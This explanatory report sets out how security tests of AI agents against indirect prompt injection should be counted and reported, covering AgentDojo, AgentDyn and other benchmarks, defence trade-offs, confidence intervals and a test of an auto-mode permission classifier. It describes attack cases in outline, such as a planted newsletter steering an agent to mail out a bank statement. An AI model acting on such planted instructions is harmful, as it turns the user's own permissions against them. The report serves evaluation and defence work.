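# Reporting standards for security tests of AI agents: cases, utility cost and results for every defence

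## What a security test of an AI agent measures

An AI agent is a language model that plans and uses tools to act for a user, for example by searching a mailbox, paying a bill, editing a file or navigating a website. A security test of an agent measures how often an attacker can make it use those abilities for the attacker's purposes, and a test of a defence measures how much the defence lowers that rate. The usual attack in these tests is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in content that the agent will read while working for the user. Results are reported as percentages, but the same percentage can describe quite different behaviour depending on what the testers counted.

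### Why text can redirect an agent

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop. The model receives a request in ordinary language, reasons about it, and issues a tool call, which is a structured command with arguments such as a recipient and an amount. The software around the model executes the call and returns the result as text. The model then decides on the next call, and so on until it gives a final answer. Strangers may have written some of the returned text, such as a hotel review or an email.

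Nothing inside the model reliably marks that text as less authoritative than the user's request. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with SQL injection, an old attack in which a database executes something typed into a web form as if it were a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database handles commands and data differently, so they can force the input to stay data. A language model has no such division and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far. In the post's example, a job candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve it. David C thinks developers may never be able to rule such attacks out entirely.

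*LLM agents security duality*, a survey by Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), points out that an agent acts with the user's permissions. If an agent with tools misreads a text, it can make a wrong payment, whereas a chatbot would only have written a wrong sentence.

### One case and its four outcomes

A security test has a user task, a set of tools, some planted content, a goal for the attacker, and a rule for deciding who succeeded. For example, a user asks an agent to find the date of a dental appointment in the mailbox and enter it in the calendar. The agent has tools for reading and sending mail and for writing calendar entries. The testers have put a newsletter containing the attacker's text in the mailbox, and the attacker wants the agent to send the user's latest bank statement to an outside address. When the agent stops, a program checks whether the appointment is in the calendar and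 whether the statement is in the sent mail.

A case pairs a user task with an attacker's goal. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calls this a "hijacking scenario" and treats it as the basic unit of a test. A run is one execution of a case, and testers may run the same case several times because a model's output varies between runs. An attempt is one try by the attacker at a case, and a budget of *k* attempts allows *k* tries.

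A run of the dental case can end in four ways. The agent may enter the appointment and not send the statement, which is the desired outcome. It may do both, in which case the user sees a correct calendar and has no reason to check the outgoing mail. It may send the statement without entering the appointment. Or it may do neither, perhaps because it made an error or because a filter flagged the newsletter and ended the run.

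Now take ten cases, made by pairing five user tasks with two attacker's goals each, and run every case once:

| Outcome | User's task | Attacker's goal | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | completed | failed | 4 |
| B | completed | reached | 2 |
| C | failed | reached | 3 |
| D | failed | failed | 1 |

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker's goal was reached:

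ASR = (B + C) / (A + B + C + D) = 5/10 = 50%

Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the agent completed the user's task:

Utility under attack = (A + B) / (A + B + C + D) = 6/10 = 60%

Benign utility needs separate runs, with the planted text taken out. If the agent completes four of the five user tasks in those runs, then:

Benign utility = tasks completed without an attack / tasks run without an attack = 4/5 = 80%

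The attack therefore reduces the share of ordinary tasks this agent completes by 20 percentage points, on top of whatever the attacker gains. The two utility figures also come from different numbers of observations. One task changes benign utility by 20 points, while one case changes each of the other two measures by 10.

The 50% and the 60% add up to more than 100% because outcome B counts towards both. The excess over 100% equals (B − D) divided by the number of cases, so it gives a minimum for the share of cases in which both sides succeeded. In the example, the minimum is 10% and the true share is 20%. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) measures this overlap directly by reporting the attack success rate among completed tasks only, B / (A + B), which would be 2/6 here. It found that this rate remained substantial for the agents it tested.

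All of this assumes one attempt per case. With several attempts, the attack success rate can be calculated per case or per attempt. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tried seven attack texts on each of 130 cases, 910 trials in all, and counted a case as broken if any of the seven worked. Suppose exactly one text had worked on each of 13 cases and none had worked on the others. The attack success rate would be 10% by case (13 of 130) and 1.4% by attempt (13 of 910). Repeating an attack without changing its text can also raise the success rate. When CAISI tried each of its attacks 25 times instead of once, average success across five attacker goals rose from 57% to 80%.

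### AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from researchers at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs, made these three measures common. It has four simulated environments: an office workspace (email, calendar and cloud drive), a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and a bank. Each holds invented data, which the agent's tool calls change as they would in a real application. Together, the environments have 74 tools and 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill from a file or summarising a day's appointments. *AgentDojo* pairs every user task with every attacker's goal in the same environment.

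AgentDojo determines success with code that inspects the state of the environment and, for user tasks, the agent's answer. Other benchmarks had used a second language model as judge, which AgentDojo avoids because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. AgentDojo also runs whole tasks from request to answer, which some tests of the time did not. InjecAgent, an earlier benchmark, feeds the agent tool outputs fixed in advance, so it cannot measure utility, as *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) notes. *AgentDyn* (2026) listed AgentDojo among the three most prevalent agent security benchmarks but found most of its tasks simple.

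The attack success rate can be misleading when read alone. In an early result from AgentDojo, more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weaker models appeared safer because a model that fails at many user tasks will often fail at the attacker's task too, even after the injection has redirected it.

Their definition of utility under attack counts a case only if the agent solves the user's task "without any adversarial side effects". Read strictly, this excludes outcome B and would lower the 60% in the ten-case example to 40%. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) evidently counts B, since it reports 72.4% utility under attack and 67.6% attack success for a model in the Slack environment before defensive training. Those figures sum to 140%, so in at least 40% of the Slack cases, 42 of 105, the agent completed both the user's task and the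 attacker's. The 72.4% is therefore far above the share of cases that went well. Publishing the four counts would remove the ambiguity, because anyone could compute every version of the measures from them.

Two totals circulate for the number of cases in AgentDojo, 629 and 949. The smaller belongs to the first version, described in the 2024 paper, and the larger to version 1.2.1 of the tasks:

| Environment | User tasks | Attacker's goals, first version | Cases, first version | Attacker's goals, version 1.2.1 | Cases, version 1.2.1 |
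|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 | 14 | 560 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | 35 | 949 |

The whole difference is in the Workspace environment, for which Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, an implementation in a UK government collection of tests, lists 14 attacker goals. According to the catalogue entry for the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, the institute wrote some of the additions, goals involving mass theft of data, and the original project later adopted them. Workspace supplies 38% of the cases in the first version and 59% in version 1.2.1, so overall rates from the two versions are not comparable.

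### Arms, baselines and the 1% claim

An arm is one configuration in a study, for example a given model with a given defence. The baseline arm has no added defence. Its purpose is to show what the attacker achieves, and what the user gets done, before anyone intervenes, and it does so only if it faces the same cases as the other arms. Bhagwatkar and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-4o model on the 949 cases with several defences. These are six of their arms:

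| Arm | Benign utility | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no defence | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Classifier that detects injections | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| User's request repeated after each tool call | 85.5% | 67.3% | 27.8% |
| Markers around outside text | 71.7% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| Only the tools the task needs | 73.1% | 56.3% | 6.8% |
| Second model that cleans tool outputs | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0.0% |

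The classifier and the restriction on tools look about equally good when compared only on attack success. But the classifier halved the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks, while the restriction on tools lowered it by about ten points. Neither loss would be visible without the baseline row.

The claim "our defence cuts attacks to 1%" omits the attack success rate without the defence, which could have been 58% or 2%. That rate can even be zero. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a gateway that authorises each tool call, and on its 20 banking cases per arm, both models had an attack success rate of zero with no defence. The gateway kept the rate at zero but lowered benign utility from 100% to 80%, because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. With 20 cases, no rate between zero and 5% is possible, so a claim of 1% has to come from a larger test or a different way of counting.

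The choice of test can also change the result. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives two results for the same Anthropic model: zero across 129 browser scenarios, and 2.0% after 15 attempts on a general test by the security firm Gray Swan.

How to interpret a defence's results also depends on which other defences the developers tried. *CT0* (2026) compared guards on 32 AgentDojo tasks under two fixed attacks. With no guard, attackers succeeded in 16 of 64 attacked episodes, and the agent completed 23 of 32 tasks when nobody attacked it. One guard reduced successful attacks to 4 but also reduced completed tasks to 13. A second guard allowed only 2 successful attacks and left 22 tasks completed, so most of the first guard's loss of completed tasks was avoidable. A reader who saw only the first guard's results could conclude that the loss was necessary for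 security.

In November 2025 Anthropic published results for its browser agent against an adaptive attacker, which revises its attacks based on the agent's responses. For the Claude Opus 4.5 model, the attack success rate was 8.0% with no added safeguards, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with the new ones. Each figure is based on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, with 100 attempts allowed per environment. The post reports more than many such announcements do, because it includes a baseline and results for an earlier defence that barely helped. But the rate is per attempt, so the share of environments in which the attacker succeeded at least once could be well above 1.4%. The post also does not report how many ordinary tasks the agent fails because of the safeguards.

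Anthropic's undated help page *Use Claude in Chrome safely* later put the rate at less than 0.08% for the current configuration, with the newer Opus 4.8 model. Compared with the 1.4%, that suggests a more than seventeenfold improvement. The page doesn't report the number of cases, a baseline or utility, so a reader cannot tell how much better safeguards, the newer model and a change in the test each contributed to the drop.

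## What the benchmark name must identify

Two published attack success rates for the same model, on the same benchmark and under an attack with the same name, differ by 16 percentage points. The leaderboard for AgentDojo, a benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues, lists 47.7% for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o with no defence. In June 2025 the maintainers of Inspect Evals ran their own implementation of AgentDojo and got 31.4%. Benign utility was almost the same (69.1% and 68.8%). For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the attack success rate was slightly higher in the new implementation (8.5% against 7.3%), so no fixed correction would make the two sets of results comparable.

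Some of the gap probably comes from the mix of cases. The leaderboard's 47.7% matches 300 successes in 629 cases, the total for the first version of the tasks. Inspect Evals uses version 1.2.1, in which Workspace supplies far more of the cases, and attacks succeed less often there. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with no defence, one of AgentDojo's stock attacks succeeded in 11.6% of Workspace cases, 26.9% of Travel cases, 37.7% of Banking cases and 60.6% of Slack cases. Those four rates can produce three different totals:

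| Method of averaging | Overall ASR |
|---|---|
| Every environment counts equally (the published total) | 34.2% |
| Every case counts equally, in the 629-case mix | 29.2% |
| Every case counts equally, in the 949-case mix | 23.3% |

The second row assumes that Workspace's original six goals have the same success rate as its later fourteen. The agent's behaviour is identical in all three rows. Moving from the older mix to the newer one lowers the total by about 6 points, which would leave much of the 16-point gap unexplained. Inspect Evals also uses its own software to run the agent and handle tool calls, and the published figures do not separate the effect of that software from the effect of the new mix.

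A benchmark name can refer to many different tests. To identify which one was run, a report must also give the benchmark's version, the suites used, the attack set, the success rule, the scoring code, the model and its version, the agent software, the tools, the permissions and the date.

### Tasks, attacks and scoring

AgentDojo has one version number for its tasks and another for the software package that runs them, and a report should give both. According to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of agentdojo*, at least six package releases changed tasks or the code that checks them, and one corrected inconsistencies in the benchmark's version numbers. The U.S. AI Safety Institute removed some tasks from its variant because they were of low quality. Deleting tasks that no agent can complete raises every agent's utility.

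A suite is an environment together with its user tasks and attacker's goals. In the example above, the attack success rate against GPT-4o was 60.6% on the Slack suite alone and 11.6% on Workspace alone. Even a report on a full run needs to list its suites, because Inspect Evals by default replaces Workspace with an extended version that has 42 user tasks and 15 goals, which makes 630 pairs of task and goal instead of 560.

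Testers can also choose or write the attack. Debenedetti and colleagues found that their standard attack text succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases when it named the user and the model correctly, but in only 23.7% when it named the wrong model. A tester who moves to a new model without updating the text therefore runs a much weaker attack under the same name. Choosing the most effective of four texts for each case added about 10 percentage points to the standard attack's success rate. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report an attack success rate of 57.7% for undefended GPT-4o in their main comparison and 34.2% in their detailed results, which use a different stock attack.

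The success rule defines what counts as reaching the attacker's goal. One goal in the Travel suite has two parts, booking an expensive hotel and emailing the user's personal information to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues recorded a success rate of zero for this goal but found that the agent often did one of the two. A rule that counted either part would have produced a higher rate, and a user whose data had leaked would probably prefer that rule.

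The scoring code can also apply the rule incorrectly. According to the notes on Ecosyste.ms, an early check for one Workspace goal sometimes recorded an attack as failed even though the agent had done what the attacker wanted. Until the developers fixed it, the bug made agents look safer than they were.

### The agent under test

A product name such as GPT-4o covers several releases. The May 2024 release completed 67 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks (69%) on the leaderboard. The August 2024 release completed about 81% in tests by Bhagwatkar and colleagues, if every task counts equally, though other parts of the set-up may have contributed to the difference. Differences between generations can be far larger. *AgentDyn* reports that the same stock attack succeeded in 37.8% of cases against GPT-4o and 0.4% against GPT-5-mini.

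Both the design of agent software and its faults affect results. AgentDojo's package once had trouble with Claude 3.5 Haiku because the model called tools by invalid names, which the provider's interface rejected when the package sent them back. If the software records an interrupted run as a failed attack, such a fault lowers both the attack success rate and utility, much as an overcautious defence would.

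In AgentDojo the tools work as described, and only some of the data they return is hostile. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests agents against attackers who may control the tool itself, including its name and description. The benchmark has 405 tools and 2,000 attack instances, and it runs real tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. The highest attack success rate was 75.8%. A low attack success rate on AgentDojo is no evidence about attacks of this kind. The MSB paper gives the number of models tested as nine in one place and ten in another, an ambiguity that an exact list would remove.

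Permissions determine how much damage a misled model can do. Hofer, Fischer and Baader's *How We Evaluate Model Risk* describes an HR assistant they built for a benchmark at the security company Snyk. Its salary tool returns any employee's record on request, and only the developer's written instructions to the model forbid disclosing other people's pay. If the tool checked who was asking, the same attack would fail whatever the model did. Requests for approval can also limit the damage. *AgentDyn* found that agents often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, which lowered utility, so it instructed them to complete every task without asking. This let the tasks run to the end but removed a point at which a real user might have refused a harmful action.

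The date matters because a provider can change a hosted model, or the filters around it, without changing its name. It also shows how long an attack had been public. *AgentDyn* suggests that developers have probably trained many newer models on widely used attack texts. An attack published in 2024 may therefore have a low success rate in 2026 because the model recognises its text, and the same model may be much less resistant to a new text.

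### The audit of three benchmarks

Listing these details makes a result traceable, but the benchmark may still measure the wrong thing. In October 2025 Bhagwatkar and colleagues published an audit of AgentDojo, Agent Security Bench and InjecAgent alongside their own defence, in which a second model cleans tool outputs. They concluded from the defence's success against the attacks that it was a strong baseline and that the benchmarks were too easy.

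Some attack texts in AgentDojo overwrote information the agent needed for the user's task. In one case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the planted text has replaced the items, the amount and the payee's account details, so even an agent that ignores the attacker cannot pay the bill. The corrected case keeps the bill intact and puts the attack text below it.

They also found success checks that were too strict. In a Slack task, the agent must summarise an article and send the summary to a colleague, Alice. The original check requires Alice's inbox to contain exactly one more message than before. If the attacker's goal is also to send Alice a message, an agent that sends both fails the check even though Alice has her summary. Debenedetti and colleagues define utility under attack as excluding adversarial side effects, which could justify failing the agent, but the check detects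 a side effect only when it is another message to Alice. Posting data to a website, for example, would leave the count unchanged.

The corrections altered one measure and left the others almost where they were. These are the results for GPT-4o with no defence:

| Measure | Original AgentDojo | Revised AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Benign utility | 83.0% | 82.0% |
| Utility under attack | 60.9% | 72.2% |
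| Attack success rate | 34.2% | 34.3% |

The repair also changes how useful the defence looks. The cleaning model raised utility under attack from 60.9% to 68.0% on the original benchmark, but only from 72.2% to 72.6% on the revised one. Most of the apparent benefit to the user came from faults in the original benchmark, although the model did reduce successful attacks on both versions.

Agent Security Bench had a more serious problem, because its testing software made part of the choice that an attack is supposed to influence. In its 400 cases, the agent has to plan a task in at least two steps and choose tools for each step. The benchmark then adds the attacker's tool to every step, whether or not the agent chose it, and counts the attack as successful if the agent calls that tool. In one case, an agent acting as a financial analyst chose a market data tool and a portfolio tool, and the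 benchmark added a fraudulent loan tool to both steps of its plan.

When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose freely from a list that still contained the attacker's tools, the attack success rate for undefended GPT-4o fell from 67.5% to 9.3%. They conclude that most of the original attack success came from the benchmark. This holds for GPT-4o but not for Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, whose rate fell only from 62.6% to 52.9%.

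The benchmark's utility measure is also weak. Its tools return fixed responses whatever the agent asks, and the score depends on whether the agent called the expected tools, in any order. Llama 3.3 70B got a perfect utility score by calling every available tool at every step. According to the audit, the benchmark also sets utility to zero whenever the agent calls an attacker's tool. The audit's results contradict this, since Llama had an attack success rate of 62.6% and utility of 96.4% in the same arm. Under the rule as described, its utility could not have exceeded 37.4%.

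InjecAgent, the third benchmark, cannot measure utility, so a defence that blocked everything would get a perfect score. Its attacks are also weak against some models. Against undefended GPT-4o, the basic version succeeded in 8.3% of cases and the enhanced version in only 3.8%, perhaps because it looked more malicious. But against Llama 3.3 70B, the enhanced version raised the rate from 69.3% to 93.0%. Some of the planted texts read like ordinary answers to the user's request, so it is unclear whether an agent that acts on them has made a mistake.

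Bhagwatkar and colleagues advise against using InjecAgent or the Agent Security Bench figures in future evaluations, and recommend their revised AgentDojo. They acknowledge that the revised version still needs stronger attacks; their own adaptive attack got past the cleaning model in some Slack cases.

The audit itself contains errors. Its summary gives 73.6% as the original attack success rate on Agent Security Bench with no defence, but the detailed results list that figure for an arm with a defence. In the revised AgentDojo results, Qwen3-32B's Workspace figures match GPT-4o's to two decimal places in four of the seven arms, with the same margins of error, probably because of a copying mistake. Readers can find both problems because the researchers published results for every model, suite and arm.

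### AgentDyn

The revised AgentDojo still consists mostly of short tasks that an agent can plan in advance. *AgentDyn* reports that only 6 of the 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to something it finds along the way. This favours defences that set the plan at the start and reject anything outside it. AgentDojo also contains few legitimate instructions in outside content, which favours defences that reject every instruction found there.

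*AgentDyn*, published in February 2026, removes both advantages. For example, a payment above $500 triggers a message telling the agent that the bank has emailed a one-time code. The agent has to follow that instruction, find the code and enter it. Every user task requires replanning of this sort and includes at least one helpful instruction from outside. The benchmark has 60 user tasks and 28 attacker's goals:

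| Suite | Tools | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 39 | 20 | 9 | 180 |
| GitHub | 34 | 20 | 9 | 180 |
| Daily Life | 27 | 20 | 10 | 200 |

Tasks in *AgentDyn* take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and involve 3.2 applications instead of 1.4. *AgentDyn* also limits more strictly where attacks can appear. An attacker who uses a web page can write only in its advertising space, which outsiders can buy, whereas AgentDojo allows the attacker's text in the main body of an innocent person's website.

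The researchers tested ten defences. Nine of them ran with GPT-4o, while Meta SecAlign is a model trained to resist injections and so replaces GPT-4o:

| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| User's request repeated after each tool call | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Markers around outside text | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| ProtectAI classifier | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
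| PIGuard classifier | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| PromptGuard2 classifier | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |
| Only the tools the task needs | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL (fixed program written in advance) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent (changing limits on tools) | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT (plan with checks on departures) | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |

Restricting the agent to the tools its task needs was among the better defences on AgentDojo, where the agent still completed 73% of ordinary tasks. On this benchmark it completed only 8%, because the defence chose the tools before the agent found out that it needed others, such as the mailbox to find a code. With CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads any outside content, the agent completed no tasks. CaMeL's attack success rate of zero is accurate, but an agent that does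 nothing would also score zero. Meta SecAlign kept most of its usefulness, but its attack success rate was 9.0%, compared with 1.9% on AgentDojo.

*AgentDyn* is designed to be a harsh test of defences that plan in advance. A company whose agent mostly performs fixed routines would lose much less than these figures suggest. If half of an agent's work resembled AgentDojo's tasks and half resembled *AgentDyn*'s, it would complete roughly 41% of ordinary tasks under the restriction on tools. This is an illustration, not a forecast, but it shows why a report should describe the kinds of task in its benchmark as well as their number.

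*AgentDyn* is less informative about security against current models. Even attacks that the researchers adapted to its scenarios succeeded in only 2.1% of cases against GPT-5-mini, 3.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.6% against GPT-5.1. The researchers accept that their attacks are weak against such models and present the benchmark mainly as a test of whether defended agents remain useful.

### Private and held-out tests

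Anyone can train a model on a public benchmark, deliberately or by accident. Dates can sometimes rule this out for older models. Bhagwatkar and colleagues note that GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, before the first AgentDojo code appeared in February 2024. That argument doesn't work for models trained since then. Benchmark developers can avoid the problem by keeping all or part of a test private.

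But secrecy would also have hidden what the audit found. Bhagwatkar and colleagues discovered the overwritten bill, the strict message count and the inserted tools because they could run the benchmarks and inspect individual cases. If Agent Security Bench had been private, outsiders would have seen an attack success rate of 67.5% for GPT-4o but could not have learned that it fell to 9.3% when the model could choose its tools freely.

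One compromise is to publish the tasks and withhold the attacks. The US and UK AI safety institutes jointly developed better, non-public attacks for AgentDojo, a benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues, according to its Inspect Evals documentation. Outsiders can then check the user tasks and success rules but cannot reproduce the attack success rates.

A report that keeps its cases private can still state the number of user tasks, attacker's goals and cases in each category, since these counts give a model nothing to train on. Hofer and colleagues publish a detailed list of attacker's goals, four types of agent, sample cases and their scoring formula, but not the number of cases. In their August 2026 snapshot, GPT 5.6 Terra has a risk score of 83 and GPT 5.5 has a score of 92, on a scale where 1,000 is the worst. Without the number of cases, or the margins of error that they plan to add,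 a reader cannot tell whether that difference is meaningful.

Nor can a reader recover an attack success rate from a score alone. For each attacker's goal, the formula is:

Risk = 1000 × min(2.5 × ASR, 1) × impact / 9

Impact is a severity rating from 0 to 9, and the result is rounded up. A score of 83 could mean an attack success rate of 3.3% for a goal with an impact of 9, or 9.9% for one with an impact of 3. Any rate above 40% gives the same score as 40%. Hofer and colleagues warn that adding categories can change a model's overall score even when the model has not changed, so both the benchmark and the score need version numbers.

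The origin of the cases shows how much of a test is held out. Part of the Snyk benchmark comes from AgentDojo and other public benchmarks, so developers may have trained on those tasks even if they never saw the rest. But Snyk's attacker writes new attack texts during each test, which makes memorising old ones less useful.

Reports also need to disclose who built and paid for the test, and any connection they have to the defences tested, so that readers can consider possible bias. A company that sells a defence may unintentionally write cases that suit it. Shared authorship does not prove bias, however. Some of the *AgentDyn* researchers also developed PIGuard and DRIFT, and neither defence did well enough on their benchmark for them to call it ready for use.

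Sample cases let outsiders look for the kinds of fault that the audit found, if the developer chooses them at random and includes the scoring code for each. If a tenth of the cases were faulty, a random sample of 5 would contain at least one faulty case 41% of the time, and a sample of 20 would do so 88% of the time. These probabilities don't apply to a hand-picked sample. When a new version replaces a private test, the developer can release the old one in full so that outsiders can check its results.

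## How many cases were tested, and what the count supports

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that none of 720 attack attempts succeeded against the company's coding agent in a new permission mode. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each. With 95% confidence, the average success rate on those 72 scenarios is below about 0.4%. For other scenarios of the same kind, the upper limit is about 4%, because repeat runs do not add new scenarios.

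### Cases, runs and distinct attacks

Runs of the same case can end differently because of how the model samples its output, the hardware, the evaluation procedure or randomness in the environment, according to *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, an abstract on the website of the machine learning conference ICLR. Repeating a case shows how consistently an agent behaves in that situation, but reveals little about how it would behave with a different document or attack.

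If 3% of the attacks testers could have chosen always work and the rest never do, a random sample of 72 attacks would miss all the working ones 11% of the time. Running each attack ten times would not change that chance, since every repeat would give the same result. A random sample of 720 different attacks would reduce it to less than one in a billion.

Real agents can give different results on the same case, so repeats have some value. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the variance of the overall score by 60%, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Using ten times as many questions, each answered once, would reduce it by 90%. Here, 72 questions answered ten times each give as precise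 a score as 180 answered once.

The number of distinct attacks is separate from the number of cases. A full run of AgentDojo version 1.2.1 has 949 cases, but a tester who uses one stock attack puts the same text into all of them and changes only the attacker's goal. The result then covers many situations but only one method of attack.

### The interval around a success rate

If *n* independent cases each have the same probability *p* of a successful attack, the number of successes *X* follows the binomial distribution:

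P(X = x) = C(n, x) × p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x)

Here C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose *x* cases out of *n*. Testers know *x* and *n* and want to estimate *p*. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests, or close to 95% if the method is approximate.

The exact, or Clopper-Pearson, interval comes directly from the binomial formula. Its lower end is the value of *p* at which *x* or more successes would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper end is the value at which *x* or fewer would have a 2.5% chance. The next three results would all appear in a summary as 50%, but their intervals differ. Five successes in ten cases, as in the first worked example above, give an interval from 19% to 81%. Fifty in 100 give 40% to 60%, and 500 in 1,000 give 47% to 53%.

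Many evaluations use a simpler formula, in which p̂ is the observed rate:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

This works for large samples with rates well away from zero, but a good defence pushes the rate towards zero. When no attack succeeds, p̂ is 0 and the interval has no width at all, as if the testers had proved that attacks never work. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated 80,000 datasets of between 3 and 100 questions and found that these intervals missed the true rate much more often than they should. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which with z = 1.96 is:

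(p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval too wide in practice. That is tolerable in a security test, because an interval that is too narrow can make a weak defence look reliable.

### When no attack succeeds

With no successes, the exact method needs only one line of algebra. The chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

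Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is close to 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

| Cases, none successful | Exact one-sided 95% bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30.0% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15.0% |
| 72 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| 129 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 720 | 0.42% | 0.42% |

A tester therefore needs 299 independent cases without a single successful attack to claim a rate below 1%. These bounds are one-sided, meaning that the whole 5% risk of error lies above the bound. A two-sided interval puts 2.5% at each end, which raises the upper limit for 72 cases from 4.1% to 5.0%. A report should therefore state which kind it uses.

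In the *aiAuthZ* test, attackers failed in all 20 banking cases even without a defence. The true attack success rate for similar cases could still have been as high as 14%, so this result is weak evidence that the undefended agent was safe. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. The documentation for *CodeIPI*, a test of coding agents, reports "Zero false positives across all models and all runs", but only 10 of its 45 samples are benign. For any one model, the false alarm rate on similar material could be as high as 26%, and rerunning the same ten samples would do little to lower that limit.

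### Anthropic's auto mode test

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user's permission before many of its actions. In auto mode, a classifier instead checks each tool call and blocks those that look destructive or outside the user's intent. A separate check looks for planted instructions in the content that tools return. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its individual and team plans in August 2026.

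Anthropic commissioned the injection test from an outside company, Trajectory Labs, which kept the 72 scenarios hidden from Anthropic. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data. The testers ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with the same browser tools and left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension. They had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, which isn't among the models in the results.

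Anthropic gives the results as percentages, from which the counts in the last column follow:

| Agent and mode | ASR | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Latest Claude models, no permission checks | 0.09% on average | about 2 of 2,160, if these are the same three models |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Auto-review mode | 5.83% | 42 of 720 |
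| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Full Access mode | 19.03% | 137 of 720 |

The two upper bounds for Claude in auto mode apply to different success rates. The 0.4% bound treats all 720 runs as independent and limits the average success rate if someone ran the same 72 attacks again under the same conditions. The rate for any single scenario could be higher, because ten failed attempts rule out only success rates above 26%.

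The 4.1% bound applies to new scenarios from the same source and assumes nothing about how similar a scenario's ten runs are. A scenario counts as broken if the attack works in any of its ten runs. None of the 72 broke, so with 95% confidence fewer than 4.1% of such scenarios would break in ten runs. The success rate per run cannot exceed that share. This second bound is the relevant one for attacks that Trajectory Labs could have written but didn't. All three Claude models faced the same 72 scenarios, so pooling their 2,160 runs would not lower the bound.

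If only about two attacks in 2,160 succeeded without permission checks, auto mode had almost nothing to prevent in this test. The zero with auto mode on is therefore mainly evidence about the newer Claude models and provides little evidence of how much the classifier adds.

Codex had a clearly higher success rate in this test, but Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the announcement, which could change the result. Reasoning settings also differed, with GPT-5.6 Sol running at maximum effort and the Claude models at high effort.

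The announcement gives the two agents' software versions but not the benchmark's name or version. It also omits how many of the users' tasks the agents completed in the 72 scenarios. Anthropic says that the classifier uses a small number of extra tokens per tool call, and that auto mode users in organisations that adopted it produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Neither claim shows how often auto mode stops legitimate work, and people who choose auto mode may have been more productive anyway.

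### Clustered results

Runs of the same scenario form a cluster, a group of observations that tend to share an outcome. Miller adjusts the standard error, the usual measure of a score's uncertainty, for this:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

Each *s* is one result, s̄ is the average of all results, and the sum covers every pair of different results within a cluster, counted in both orders. If results in a cluster tend to lie on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the results are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

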